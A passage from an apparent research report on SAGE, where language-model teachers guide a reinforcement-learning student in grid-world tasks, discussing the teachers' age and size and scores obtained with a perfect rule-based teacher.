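Most of the general-purpose teachers in these experiments were small or are now old. ChatGLM-turbo and Vicuna-7b date from 2023, Gemini-1.5-Flash from 2024, and Gemma 3-27B from 2025. Qwen3.5-27B came out in 2026 but is a mid-sized open model. Only GPT-5, released in August 2025, was among the strongest models of its time. The cyber-defence teacher has 8 billion parameters, and the robot teachers are specialised models that would not be useful in a grid world.

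The teacher models are all well behind the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In Li and colleagues' test of choosing the next action, even models newer than SAGE's teachers, from the same two families, were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. A current frontier model might well solve ColoredDoorKey alone, in which case the student would no longer outperform its teacher on that task.

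SAGE's results with a perfect teacher give a rough idea of how much a better model could help. At 100,000 steps, replacing Qwen with the rule-based program raised the student's score from 0.103 to 0.697 in FrozenLake and from 0 to 10 in EZPoints, so the teacher was the main obstacle in those environments. In LavaGap, a perfect teacher only brought the student back to the score PPO reaches without a teacher. In GoToDoor, the score rose from 0.147 to 0.268 and hardly changed with further training.
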